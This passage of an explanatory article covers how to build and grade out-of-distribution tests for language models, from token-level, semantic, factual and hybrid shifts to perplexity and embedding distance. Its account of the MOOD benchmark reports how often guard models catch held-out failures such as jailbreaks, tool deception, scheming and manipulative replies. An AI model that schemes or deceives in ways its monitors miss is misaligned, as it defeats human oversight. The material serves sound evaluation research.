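# Testing language models out of distribution: token-level, semantic, factual and hybrid shifts, and how to grade them

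## What out-of-distribution means for a language model

In machine learning, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data a model learned from, and in-distribution when it resembles that data. The distinction matters because good performance on familiar inputs is weak evidence of good performance on unfamiliar ones, and the people who deploy a model rarely control what users type into it. A large language model, the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that learns from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. The distinction is hard to draw for these models because a prompt can be unfamiliar in the pieces of text that make it up, in its meaning, in the facts it concerns, or in several of these at once.

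### Tokens, pretraining and post-training

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are pieces drawn from a fixed vocabulary, and passes the language model a number for each one. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step. The method starts with single bytes (in plain English text, one byte is one character), then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a body of text into a new token and adds it to the vocabulary. The tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to new text, so it always cuts a given string the same way. This is the string's canonical tokenization. Because the vocabulary keeps the smaller pieces, other sequences of tokens, called non-canonical tokenizations, can spell the same string. For example, "cat" could be one token, "c" and "at", or three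 single letters. The number of non-canonical tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text, and ordinary training contains none of them.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. For OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released a copy after each step, *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three post-training steps: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses; direct preference optimization, which trains it to favour the better of two responses; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. The developers of the later Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining and 45 billion for post-training,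 a ratio of about 130 to 1, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). So a prompt may be of a kind that is common on the web but rare in post-training, as is probably true of a page of server logs with no question attached.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians had terms for changes of distribution long before chatbots. Write x for an input and y for its correct output. A distribution shift occurs when the distribution at test time differs from the one in training, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, sorts such shifts by which part of the distribution moves:

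- Covariate shift: the inputs p(x) change, while the relation p(y|x) between an input and its correct output stays the same. A program that learned to sort customers' complaints from plain emails now receives the same complaints in engineers' jargon.

- Label shift: the mix of outputs p(y) changes, while p(x|y), the look of the inputs that go with each output, stays the same. A spam filter that learned from mail that was half spam moves to an inbox where one message in a hundred is spam.

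- Concept shift: p(y|x) itself changes. "Which team does Messi play for?" had the answer Paris Saint-Germain until 2023 and Inter Miami afterwards.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) reports that most research on generalisation in language processing focuses on covariate shift. This shift is attractive to study because the task stays the same, so a fall in accuracy shows that the model had learned something narrower than the task. Another survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), describes large language models as fairly resilient to mild covariate shift because their training data is broad, but liable to degrade abruptly when the shift is severe, as with a different language or highly specialised jargon. If that pattern is typical, a test at a single distance from the training data could easily miss the drop in accuracy, or measure accuracy only after it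 has fallen.

### Why the boundary blurs

All of these definitions assume that someone can say what the training distribution was. This is easy for an image classifier. If a developer trains one on photographs of dog breeds and then shows it a cat, the cat is out-of-distribution because the training set contained no cats. The classifier has no label for cats, so it will name some breed of dog.

A writer on an AI safety forum asked what the equivalent of the cat would be for a language model. An unseen token is an unlikely candidate, because the vocabulary is fixed and all but a few of its tokens appeared in training. An unseen string of tokens is not enough either. The writer made up a noun, "fnurzle", defined it as a pink, round, noisy, corrugated glass object 2.5 inches across, and asked a model what would happen if someone dropped one in a living room. The model replied that it would probably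 shatter, which is a sensible answer to a prompt that almost certainly nobody had written before.

Counts of repeated text support the writer's claim. The usual measure is the share of a text's n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words or tokens, that never occur in the training data. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) gives a toy example with letters as tokens. If the training corpus holds only "hello" and "world", the string "lloyd" has one new letter out of five, two new pairs out of four and two new triples out of three, and both of its four-letter runs are new. The share of new runs rises with length because any run that contains a new run is itself new.

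The same is true of real text. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that in held-out Wikipedia articles from the Wikitext-103 dataset, 6% of two-word runs and 31% of three-word runs were absent from the training portion. In text that models generated, runs of more than six words were almost always new. This threshold does not seem to change much with a far larger training corpus. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) checked the output of two families of models against their full, public training data, and used only runs of four to six words because nearly all shorter runs had occurred in the data and nearly all longer ones had not. Both findings about long runs concern text written by models, but a twenty-word prompt that someone composes afresh will nearly always be new in the same sense. If "new string" meant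 "out-of-distribution", practically all use of a chatbot would be out-of-distribution and the term would not be useful.

Developers mostly do not publish their pretraining data, and Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, give this as the reason OOD examples are so hard to define for large models. They describe two workarounds in use: artificial examples, and real data from after a model's training cutoff. Publishing the data would not fully solve the problem. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) attributes the blurred boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution text to the breadth and variety of web-scale text, and that problem remains even when anyone can search the corpus, as with OLMo.

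One way to make the boundary sharp again is to train a model on a narrow, clean corpus. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain essentially no typing errors. The researchers put a single typo into a chosen percentage of the words in each test story. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how a tokenizer split the word. Typos are out-of-distribution for this model, and the percentage of misspelled words controls the size of the shift. However, the result is for a small model trained on clean text. The web is full of typos, so the same misspelled stories would be much less unfamiliar to a commercial chatbot.

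Another approach defines out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to a task. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) treats a task as a fixed function from inputs to an answer. One setting counts as in-distribution, and the OOD settings change either background details that don't affect the answer (a lira sign replaces the dollar sign in a task about price tags) or the values of the inputs (names from another language). The paper reports that these changes lower accuracy in practice, but lower accuracy should not be the criterion for OOD. Yang and colleagues come close to making it one when they call a text classifier OOD if it performs significantly worse on the shifted text. If lower accuracy made an input OOD, the claim that models do worse out of distribution would be true by definition, and no experiment could contradict it.

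Defining OOD by the input alone avoids the circularity. Before building the test, the tester names a body of text as the reference distribution. An input is in-distribution if it is typical of that text and out-of-distribution if it is rare in it or absent from it. OOD is therefore a matter of degree and always relative to the text named. This definition also partly answers the forum question. The fnurzle prompt is a new string, but people often define a word and then ask about it, and glass things break when they fall. The prompt is typical in the respects that bear on the answer, so it is more useful to ask in which respect a prompt is unusual than whether it is unusual at all.

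### Four categories, one question

The easy question "In which country is the city of Surat?" is the base item, the in-distribution question from which shifted versions are made. Surat is a large city in western India. Applying four kinds of shift to this question gives four test items. In the rows for single characters, a dot marks each boundary between tokens.

| Item | Prompt | Correct response |
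|---|---|---|
| Base item | In which country is the city of Surat? | India |
| Token-level shift | I·n· ·w·h·i·c·h· ·c·o·u·n·t·r·y· ·i·s· ·t·h·e· ·c·i·t·y· ·o·f· ·S·u·r·a·t·? | India |
| Semantic shift | A lighthouse keeper on the Moon sorts postcards by country, with a parrot to check the labels. The next card shows Surat. In which country is the city of Surat? | India |
| Factual shift | In which country is the city of Norminsk? | Abstention |
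| Hybrid shift | I·n· ·w·h·i·c·h· ·c·o·u·n·t·r·y· ·i·s· ·t·h·e· ·c·i·t·y· ·o·f· ·N·o·r·m·i·n·s·k·? | Abstention |

A token-level shift changes a text's characters or tokens without changing its meaning or correct answer. The question about Surat has 38 characters, so splitting it into single characters gives the model 38 tokens, where the canonical tokenization would give about ten. The question would look the same to a reader on a screen. Typing errors are also token-level shifts, since they change the spelling but not the question.

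In a semantic shift, the topic, scenario or combination of ideas is unusual, but the spelling is normal, the sentences are fluent and the tokenizer splits them as usual. Lighthouses, parrots, postcards and the Moon are all common in web text, but they rarely appear together. The answer is still India as long as the story doesn't change which country Surat is in. If the keeper's logbook recorded that Surat had joined another country, the right answer would depend on the story, and the item would no longer test the effect of unusual meaning alone.

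In a factual shift, the wording is ordinary but refers to something outside the model's knowledge or contrary to it, such as an invented entity, a later event or an altered fact. One example is Norminsk, a city that does not exist. The name comes from a set of statements that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built to be neither true nor false. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, list it as an example alongside the real city of Surat. A model asked which country Norminsk is in should abstain, by saying that it does not know of such a city or that there seems to be none. "Russia" is a reasonable guess from the ending "-insk", but it is wrong. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would get full marks on Norminsk and none on Surat, so a single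 score pooled over both kinds of item would mean very little.

The hybrid item combines two of these shifts, and abstention is again correct. A model can fail on it in a way that neither shift would cause alone. Suppose a model, given the letters of Norminsk one by one, mistakes the name for Minsk and answers "Belarus". The reply looks like a failure to abstain, but the error came from misreading the name. To identify that cause, a tester needs the same model's answers to Surat in single characters and to Norminsk in its canonical tokens.

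In statistical terms, the token-level and semantic items are covariate shifts because the input changes but the correct answer does not. Factual shifts are more mixed. A question about a later event can be a concept shift, as with Messi's transfer. For the question about the invented city, the correct response is to abstain, which was never correct for the base item.

### A working scheme, and a clash of terms

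This four-way division is a working scheme for building tests, not a standard, and other researchers classify shifts differently. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety and security test suite for language models, separates word-level changes, such as replacing modern words with Shakespearean ones, from sentence-level changes, such as paraphrasing in the style of the Bible. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes local shifts, which come from transforming existing texts, for example by adding noise to the characters, from global shifts, which do not easily reduce to such a transformation. By that definition, the Surat and Norminsk items are all local shifts, since each is an edit of the same base item.

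The nearest earlier scheme also uses the term "semantic shift", but with a different meaning. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), Arora, Huang and He noted that there was little consensus on a formal definition of OOD examples. They sorted these examples into semantic shift and background shift, and the main detection methods behave differently on the two. Both terms come from text classification, where a model assigns each text to one of a fixed list of classes. Baran, Baran and colleagues explain them in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023). Semantic shift means that new classes appear, as when a classifier trained on newsgroup posts about computers receives posts about sports or politics. Background shift means that the source or style of the text changes while the classes can stay the same, as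 when a classifier trained to label film reviews positive or negative is given Yelp reviews.

With those meanings, the labels in the table nearly swap. The lighthouse item, a semantic shift in the four-way scheme, is closer to a background shift because its setting is strange but its answer is the usual one. The Norminsk item is closer to what the classification literature calls semantic shift because the correct response isn't in the list of countries. A published result on how well a method detects "semantic shift" may therefore apply to invented cities but be of little use for parrots on the Moon.

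## Choosing the reference distribution, the behaviour to measure and the base items

Before writing any shifted item, a tester has to decide which body of text counts as familiar, what to grade in the model's response, and which ordinary questions to start from. It helps to decide in that order, because the reference text limits which models the tester can use, and the behaviour being graded limits which questions are suitable.

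### The reference distribution

The most direct reference is the pretraining corpus, if the model's developers have published it. With a searchable corpus such as OLMo's, a tester can check whether the name "Norminsk" appears in the model's training text. For a model somebody else trained, no other reference supports a claim that the name was absent. This method rules out most commercial chatbots, because their developers keep the data private. A search also matches wording rather than ideas, so finding no match is good evidence that an invented name is new but much weaker evidence that a scenario is new.

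A tester who trains the model can instead choose what to leave out of the training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* to study guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe conversations. Existing guard models have learned from vast safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own on about 534,000 ordinary instruction-following conversations and 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They kept seven known kinds of failure out of this training set and built a test set for each. The resulting benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

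Four of the test sets use prompts that are unlike the training data. These cover jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training), two kinds of deception about software tools, and insecure code. The other three pair ordinary prompts with unusual replies, in which the assistant schemes, flatters the user extravagantly, or tries to control what the user does.

To check the exclusions, Feng and colleagues gave a language model a description of each failure and had it look for matches in samples of the data. It found the failure in 93% to 100% of the test conversations. In the training data, the rate was mostly under 1%, but it reached 7.8% for controlling replies. The researchers attribute most of the training-data matches to mistakes by the judging model. If the matches for controlling replies were correct, the guard models trained on roughly 6,600 such replies, which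 could help explain why these models caught that failure more often than any other.

The guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kinds while wrongly flagging 1% of safe ones. On the seven held-out failures it caught 31.3% on average, ranging from none of the insecure code to 82.7% of the controlling replies. Adding two detectors that measure how much a conversation differs from the training data raised the average to 39.2%. (The paper's own averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, are higher because they include the familiar kinds.) However, such detectors react to any gap in the reference, including unintended ones. With one of them, the system flagged 98.4% of a set of harmless conversations in Swahili, and this fell to 7.6% after the researchers added just 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data.

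MOOD's failures are new relative to the restricted training set but not to pretraining, since the web has plenty of flattery and insecure code. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little because models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly from post-training. That is plausible, but the claim is then only that the guard model had no labelled examples of the failure, though the underlying language model had probably been trained on text containing many. A tester who also wants to control pretraining has to train a model from scratch, as with the small model trained only on typo-free stories, and the results then apply to a toy model. Either way, the conclusions are about models the tester trained and extend to a commercial chatbot only by analogy.

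Prompts from real users support a different claim, that an input is unusual among the things people ask. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access in exchange for their data. Their study, LENS, took the first prompt and reply from 479,000 English conversations and split them by date, by location, and by user group (how early people joined and how often they wrote). They then fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets, which gave 81 models, and tested these on prompts from a later period, another group or another place, for a total of 192 pairings of training and test prompts.

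For each pairing, the model being tested and a rival trained on prompts from the same source as the test answered the same questions, and GPT-4o picked the better reply. The table gives the averages. MAUVE measures how similar two collections of text are on a scale from 0 to 1, and random samples of WildChat prompts score 0.96 against each other.

| Training and test prompts differ in | Similarity (MAUVE) | Comparisons lost to the rival | Comparisons won |
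|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper's summary figure, a 73% average loss, is the share of head-to-head comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy. On the date split, the models won nearly as often as they lost. The measured size of a shift also did not predict its effect well. User groups were slightly more alike than time periods, yet the loss rate on the user split was about twice as high. The design may partly explain this, because on the date split the rival's training prompts came from a span that included all the months the other model had trained on. Those two models therefore had much more in common than models trained on different user groups.

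The study took about 1,200 hours on a single A100, a data-centre chip, mostly for training. Using WildChat only as a reference for an existing chatbot takes little compute. But a prompt can be rare among users and still common in pretraining, and prompts from 2023 and 2024 may not resemble what people ask now. For an open model, the published corpus is probably the better choice, at least for items like Norminsk, where a search can confirm that the item is new. For a commercial chatbot, user prompts are the practical option.

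### The behaviour to measure

Accuracy, the share of right answers, suits the token-level and semantic versions of the Surat question because the correct answer is always India. The main danger is bad grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. It found that much of the models' apparent sensitivity to wording came from the scoring, which often rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. A grader for Surat should accept both "India" and "It's in Gujarat, India".

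Accuracy is also a poor measure when models abstain. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) scored replies such as "unclear" and "impossible to answer" as incorrect, which is reasonable for yes-or-no questions that have an answer. The same rule would penalise the only correct response to a question about Norminsk. Even for Surat, it would hide the difference between a model that stops answering when the question is split into single characters and one that answers "Pakistan", which is a worse failure. It is safer to record whether each reply was right, wrong or an abstention, and to compute scores afterwards.

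Refusal looks similar but needs different items. A model that refuses is declining a request that its training discourages, whether or not it has the answer. To study this, a tester needs base items that the model normally refuses, so trivia questions won't work. The tester then checks whether the model still refuses the shifted versions.

Consistency means giving the same answer across versions of an item. Measuring it requires no answer key, but a model that always says "Pakistan" is perfectly consistent even when it is wrong. The usual statistic is the flip rate, the share of items whose answer changes, but papers count flips differently. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) counts a change in any direction and computes the rate separately for each strength of edit, which suits a test that grades shifts by strength. *Fragile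 Reasoning* (2026) counts only changes from right to wrong, so a shift that corrects as many answers as it breaks still looks harmful.

A flip rate also means little without a comparison. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate alone is not evidence of gender bias.

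Finally, a tester with access to a model's weights can examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A common method is to train an activation classifier, a small program that predicts from these numbers whether the answer will be right. Testers can't do this with most commercial chatbots because they don't have access to the weights. The method also tests only whether failures can be detected from inside the model, so it can supplement a measure of the answers but not replace it.

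### Separating the variables from the background

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, by Jing Huang, Junyi Tao and colleagues, offers a useful way to write base items. It separates the variables that determine the answer from the rest of the prompt, which is the background. In the price tag task, the variables are a lower bound, an upper bound and a price, and the answer is yes exactly when the price lies between the bounds.

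The Surat question has one variable, the city, and the rule is a lookup table from cities to countries. Splitting the question into characters or adding a lighthouse keeper to it changes only the background. Replacing Surat with Norminsk gives the variable a value that is not in the table. By writing out each base item this way, the tester knows in advance which edits should not change the answer.

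Huang and colleagues define shift relative to the task because the training data is often unavailable and, even when it is available, nobody knows which of its features the model relies on. They built two OOD settings for each of five tasks and tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on them.

| Task | What the model must do | OOD settings, with accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
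| Indirect object identification | Give the one name that a short text does not repeat | Chinese names (98% to 83%); the task reworded as a story with a question (98% to 71%) |
| PriceTag | Judge whether a price lies between two amounts | A different currency sign (96% to 91%); typos (96% to 80%) |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | A template in another language (90% to 86%); worked examples that all come from one country (90% to 78%) |
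| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on (65% to 60%); an extra option claiming that A is correct (65% to 55%) |
| UnlearnHP | Follow an instruction to feign ignorance of Harry Potter when asked about a passage | Longer passages (97% to 96%); a reworded request (97% to 92%) |

The researchers deliberately picked changes that lowered accuracy. The falls therefore show that harmful background changes exist, but not how common they are.

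They then tried to predict from the model's internal activations which answers would be wrong. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts with prompts that the model solves. The researchers find the part of the activations that carries a key variable. Copying this part from one solved prompt into another changes the answer in the expected way. They then copy the same part from a new prompt into several solved prompts and check whether the model gives the answer that the copied value implies. The more consistently it does, the more likely the model is to answer the new prompt correctly.

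The researchers scored each method by AUROC, here the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. On familiar PriceTag prompts, an activation classifier reading the last token of the prompt scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. With a different currency sign, the classifier fell to 0.627 and simulation to 0.856. Simulation was the best method in eight of the ten out-of-distribution settings. One exception was the longer Harry Potter passages, where the probability the model assigned to its own answer scored higher than simulation (0.931 against 0.860).

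The advantage is real but may not hold across models and benchmarks. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) adapted the method to predict whether models had correctly judged their own programs. When the programming language changed, AUROC for Qwen3-Coder-30B fell from 0.76 to 0.73 with counterfactual simulation and from 0.76 to 0.67 with an ordinary activation classifier. For the second model, gpt-oss-20b, neither causal method significantly outperformed the best alternative, and no method transferred reliably from one benchmark to the other. Testers who want to use internal states as a measure should check their chosen method on the model they are testing.

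The prompts from the original study are public. AIMS's *OOD-Prediction* lists 142,805 of them and records whether the model under test answered each one correctly. They are a reasonable source of base items, but the tester would have to rerun them on any other model.

### Which questions to keep

A question should become a base item only if the model answers it reliably, it has one checkable answer, and the tester can apply every category of shift to it.

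A reliable score takes more than one run per question, because chatbots normally choose their tokens partly at random. Cacioli (2026, *Beyond the Mean*) put 2,000 exam questions to four small models ten times each and estimated that three runs per question give a reliability of 0.90, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable scores. That figure is for the whole set, in which each model got many questions right every time or wrong every time. Three runs are less reliable for judging a single question. A model that gets a question right 80% of the time will pass three runs in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), so ten runs are better if the budget allows.

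The wording should vary too. *Position* (2025) sampled seven small open models 20 times per question and found that accuracy typically differed by 10 to 50 percentage points between natural phrasings, depending on the model and the task. A question the model answers correctly in only one phrasing is a bad base item, since almost any edit will appear to make the model fail.

The second check, that each question has a single checkable answer, excludes more questions than one might expect. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks because wrong labels and ambiguous questions were hiding real failures. Huang and colleagues removed cities whose country is in political dispute. Before adding the option that claims A is correct to their multiple-choice questions, they also dropped every question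 whose answer was A, because it would then have had two right answers.

That last example shows why the tester must recheck the answer after each shift. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses a sensible criterion: an edit preserves meaning if it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. A language model checked 100 examples of each kind of edit on each benchmark, and three human experts checked 35 for the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted words. Skipping this check can exaggerate the measured effect of a shift. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested grammatical judgement with common and rare words. On the sentence types where rare words lowered accuracy, the drop was 6.7 points, but only 4.2 on items where at least two of three native speakers agreed with the intended answer.

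Each item must be shifted in every category, which rules out some otherwise good questions. "What is 7 times 8?" has no factual version, because there are no invented numbers to ask about. "How many letters are in 'parrot'?" is a poor choice for token-level shifts, since a typo can change the answer and splitting the word into letters helps the model. The Surat question has neither problem. Questions with many possible answers are also better than yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time.

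### The cost of starting from right answers

Keeping only questions that the model already gets right makes the results easy to interpret, because every wrong answer to a shifted version is a new error. But it also means that scores can only fall. Suppose a shift turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right. Accuracy on the whole pool of questions does not change, but a tester who kept only the questions the model originally got right will see the 50 losses and none of the gains.

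A second problem is regression to the mean, where items chosen for an extreme score tend to score closer to average the next time. Suppose a model always answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and answers each of the other 400 correctly half the time. If we keep only the questions it gets right in a single run, we keep about 800, made up of the 600 reliable ones and about 200 of the others. When we run those 800 again unchanged, the model gets about 700 right, so accuracy falls from 100% to 87.5% without any distribution shift. Requiring three correct runs in a row would keep about 650 questions and reduce the spurious fall to roughly 4 points.

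Cacioli's comparison of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 shows the pattern. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points with the update. But among 187 questions that Llama 3 got right at least 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 was reliably worse on 105 and reliably better on none. Among 454 questions that Llama 3 mostly got wrong, Llama 3.1 was reliably better on 163 and worse on none. Cacioli attributes the asymmetry partly to regression to the mean and partly to real differences between the versions. A tester who had kept only the questions Llama 3 did well on would have reported that the update made the model worse.

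Switching off the randomness does not solve this. Cacioli compared the two Llama versions using a single deterministic run of each. Of the questions whose result changed, a quarter had shown no reliable change over ten samples. The comparison also missed 42% of the questions that had shown a reliable change.

A tester can easily correct for regression to the mean by selecting base items on one set of runs, discarding those scores, and running the unshifted items again alongside the shifted ones. In the example above, the baseline would be 87.5% instead of 100%, and only a fall below 87.5% would be attributed to the shift. Fresh runs do not remove the ceiling, so it helps to keep a second group of questions that the model gets right only some of the time. This group is noisier and needs more runs per item, but it can show whether a shift ever improves accuracy. Huang and colleagues similarly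 chose prompts with high but imperfect accuracy, because they needed some wrong answers to predict.

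## Measuring how far a prompt lies from the reference

Unless testers measure how unusual each shifted item is, they have to set the levels of a test by intuition. They can measure how badly a model predicts the text, how often the text's word sequences occur in a corpus, or how close its meaning is to anything in that corpus. These measures often give different results because they depend on different features of the text, so which one to use depends on the shift.

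### Perplexity

A language model gives each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity turns those probabilities into one figure for how badly the model predicted the text. For a text of N tokens, u₁ to u_N, the formula is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all N tokens. An equivalent recipe is to multiply the probabilities together, take the Nth root, and divide 1 by the result. If a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. If an unexpected word lowers the third probability to 0.01, the product becomes 1/3,200 and the perplexity rises to 7.52.

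Perplexity is an average over tokens, so a single unlikely token affects it less in a longer prompt. In a 40-token prompt, the same drop in one token's probability, from 0.5 to 0.01, raises perplexity by only about 10%. One strange name in a long story may barely change it, so it is best to compare items of similar length or to look only at the probabilities of the changed tokens.

Perplexity is a plausible measure of distance because training raises the probability of text that resembles the training data. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* offers some direct evidence from the open model Pythia-12B. The model predicted the last token of a sequence better when the whole sequence had appeared in its training data, and better still when it had appeared often. For sequences of more than ten tokens, the loss (the negative log of the probability) was about half as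 large if the sequence had appeared in the training data.

Perplexity is only a loose measure of unfamiliarity, though, because it is also high for text that is merely hard to guess. Thousands of names can follow "the city of", so "Surat" gets a low probability there however often the model has read it. A low perplexity also doesn't mean that the model is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, for a wide class of language models, if a model is confident and correct on a long enough input, there is another input on which its prediction is wrong but its log-perplexity is close to zero. The same paper followed a model through training and found that distribution shift was a key reason why a less accurate version sometimes had lower perplexity.

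Computing perplexity requires the probability of every token in the prompt, which most commercial services don't return. A tester can compute perplexity with an open model instead, but the result then measures distance from that model's training data. A base model, which has had only pretraining, is probably the better choice, since post-training changes the probabilities a model assigns to text.

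### Counting word runs in an open corpus

N-gram novelty, the share of a text's n-token sequences that don't appear in the reference corpus, measures distance without using a model. It works only with short sequences, since nearly all long ones are new. *Rusty-DAWG* searched the Pile, an open training corpus, for sequences from human text written after the corpus's cutoff date, and found that about 5% of two-token sequences and 98% of ten-token sequences were new.

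Novelty also treats a run that occurs once like a run that occurs a million times. The log-average n-gram count keeps the frequencies. If a text has m runs and c(gᵢ) is the number of times the run gᵢ occurs in the corpus, then

log-average count = log( (1/m) × Σ c(gᵢ) )

and a higher value means a more familiar text. This measure has its own weakness, which the Surat question shows. Counting in words for simplicity, "In which country is the city of Surat" contains three six-word runs, and only the last includes the name. Suppose the corpus contains these runs 500, 400 and 6 times. The average is 302 and its natural log is 5.71. Replacing Surat with Norminsk changes the 6 to 0, and the score falls to 5.70. The one word that matters has almost no effect because the common opening dominates the average. N-gram novelty does better here, rising from zero to one third. (If none of the runs occur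 in the corpus, the log-average count is undefined, so the tester also needs a rule for that case.)

Both measures require a corpus to search. Dolma, the three-trillion-token pretraining corpus of the OLMo models, is open, and the infini-gram search service counts how often a string occurs in it. A tester can use these counts to confirm that an invented name is absent, to sort real cities by how often they appear, and to check whether perplexity is lower for the more common ones. For a model with private training data, counts in Dolma are only a rough guide to how often a string appears in that data.

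### Paraphrases and embedding distance

"Name the country that Surat belongs to" asks the same thing as the base item but shares no two-word sequence with it. Any measure based on matching word sequences therefore exaggerates how new a paraphrase is. Developers face the same problem when they try to remove benchmark questions from their training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, checks for shared eight-token sequences and acknowledges that this will not find paraphrased or translated questions.

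Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such searches miss. They searched Olmo 3's open training data for semantic duplicates, examples that set essentially the same task as a benchmark question in different words. A standard search for shared runs of 13 tokens caught 6.09% of the duplicates they found for CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems, and 0.10% of those for MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises.

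They found the duplicates with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of a text y relative to a corpus C as its distance from the closest document d:

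novelty(y) = min over d in C of ( 1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)) )

where φ is the embedding. If the closest document has a cosine similarity of 0.9, the novelty is 0.1. They designed the measure for text that models write, but nothing in the formula prevents a tester from applying it to prompts.

Raw similarities are hard to interpret because search systems favour short documents and information near the start of a document. Davydov and colleagues correct for this by dividing each score by the median score of new human-written text of the same length and domain. A result near 1 means the text is about as close to the corpus as new human-written text. For a test set, ordinary user prompts of the same length would be a sensible baseline.

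Close matches still have to be read, because some are not duplicates. In the Olmo 3 study, 60% to 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, and the rest were merely on a similar subject. The distinction affects performance. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, fine-tuning on duplicates of half the questions raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning on the closest texts that were not duplicates barely changed it. The search also takes a lot of compute. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 chips to embed all of Olmo 3's post-training data and just 1% of its pretraining data.

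Embedding distance also misses some shifts. If a tester splits the Surat question into single-character tokens, the string is unchanged, so its embedding and its distance from the corpus stay the same. Altered facts are also hard to detect, because "Surat is in India" and "Surat is in Pakistan" are about the same subject and probably have similar embeddings.

### Perplexity as a common scale

The most thorough attempt to put several kinds of shift on one scale used perplexity. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, wanted to know whether a model's internal distinction between true and false statements survives changes in how the statements look. They tested ten models, nine of them instruction-tuned, on four data sets: True-False (simple statements about topics such as cities and animals), MMLU and OpenBookQA (exam-style questions), and TruthfulQA (questions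 that invite common misconceptions). For the three question sets, they paired each question with one of its candidate answers and treated the pair as a statement. They then altered the statements in five ways:

- Typos: one to five random character edits.

- Punctuation noise: a stray symbol every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters.

- Yoda word order: "Much to learn, you still have."

- Negation, which reverses whether a statement is true.

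- Machine translation into French and Spanish.

The researchers measured how well they could tell true statements from false ones by training two classifiers, one linear and one non-linear, on the model's activations at the last token. They also used a third method, P(True), in which they asked the model whether the statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They trained and tested the classifiers on statements altered in the same way, so a lower AUROC means that true and false statements had become harder to separate, not just that a classifier trained on clean text had failed to transfer.

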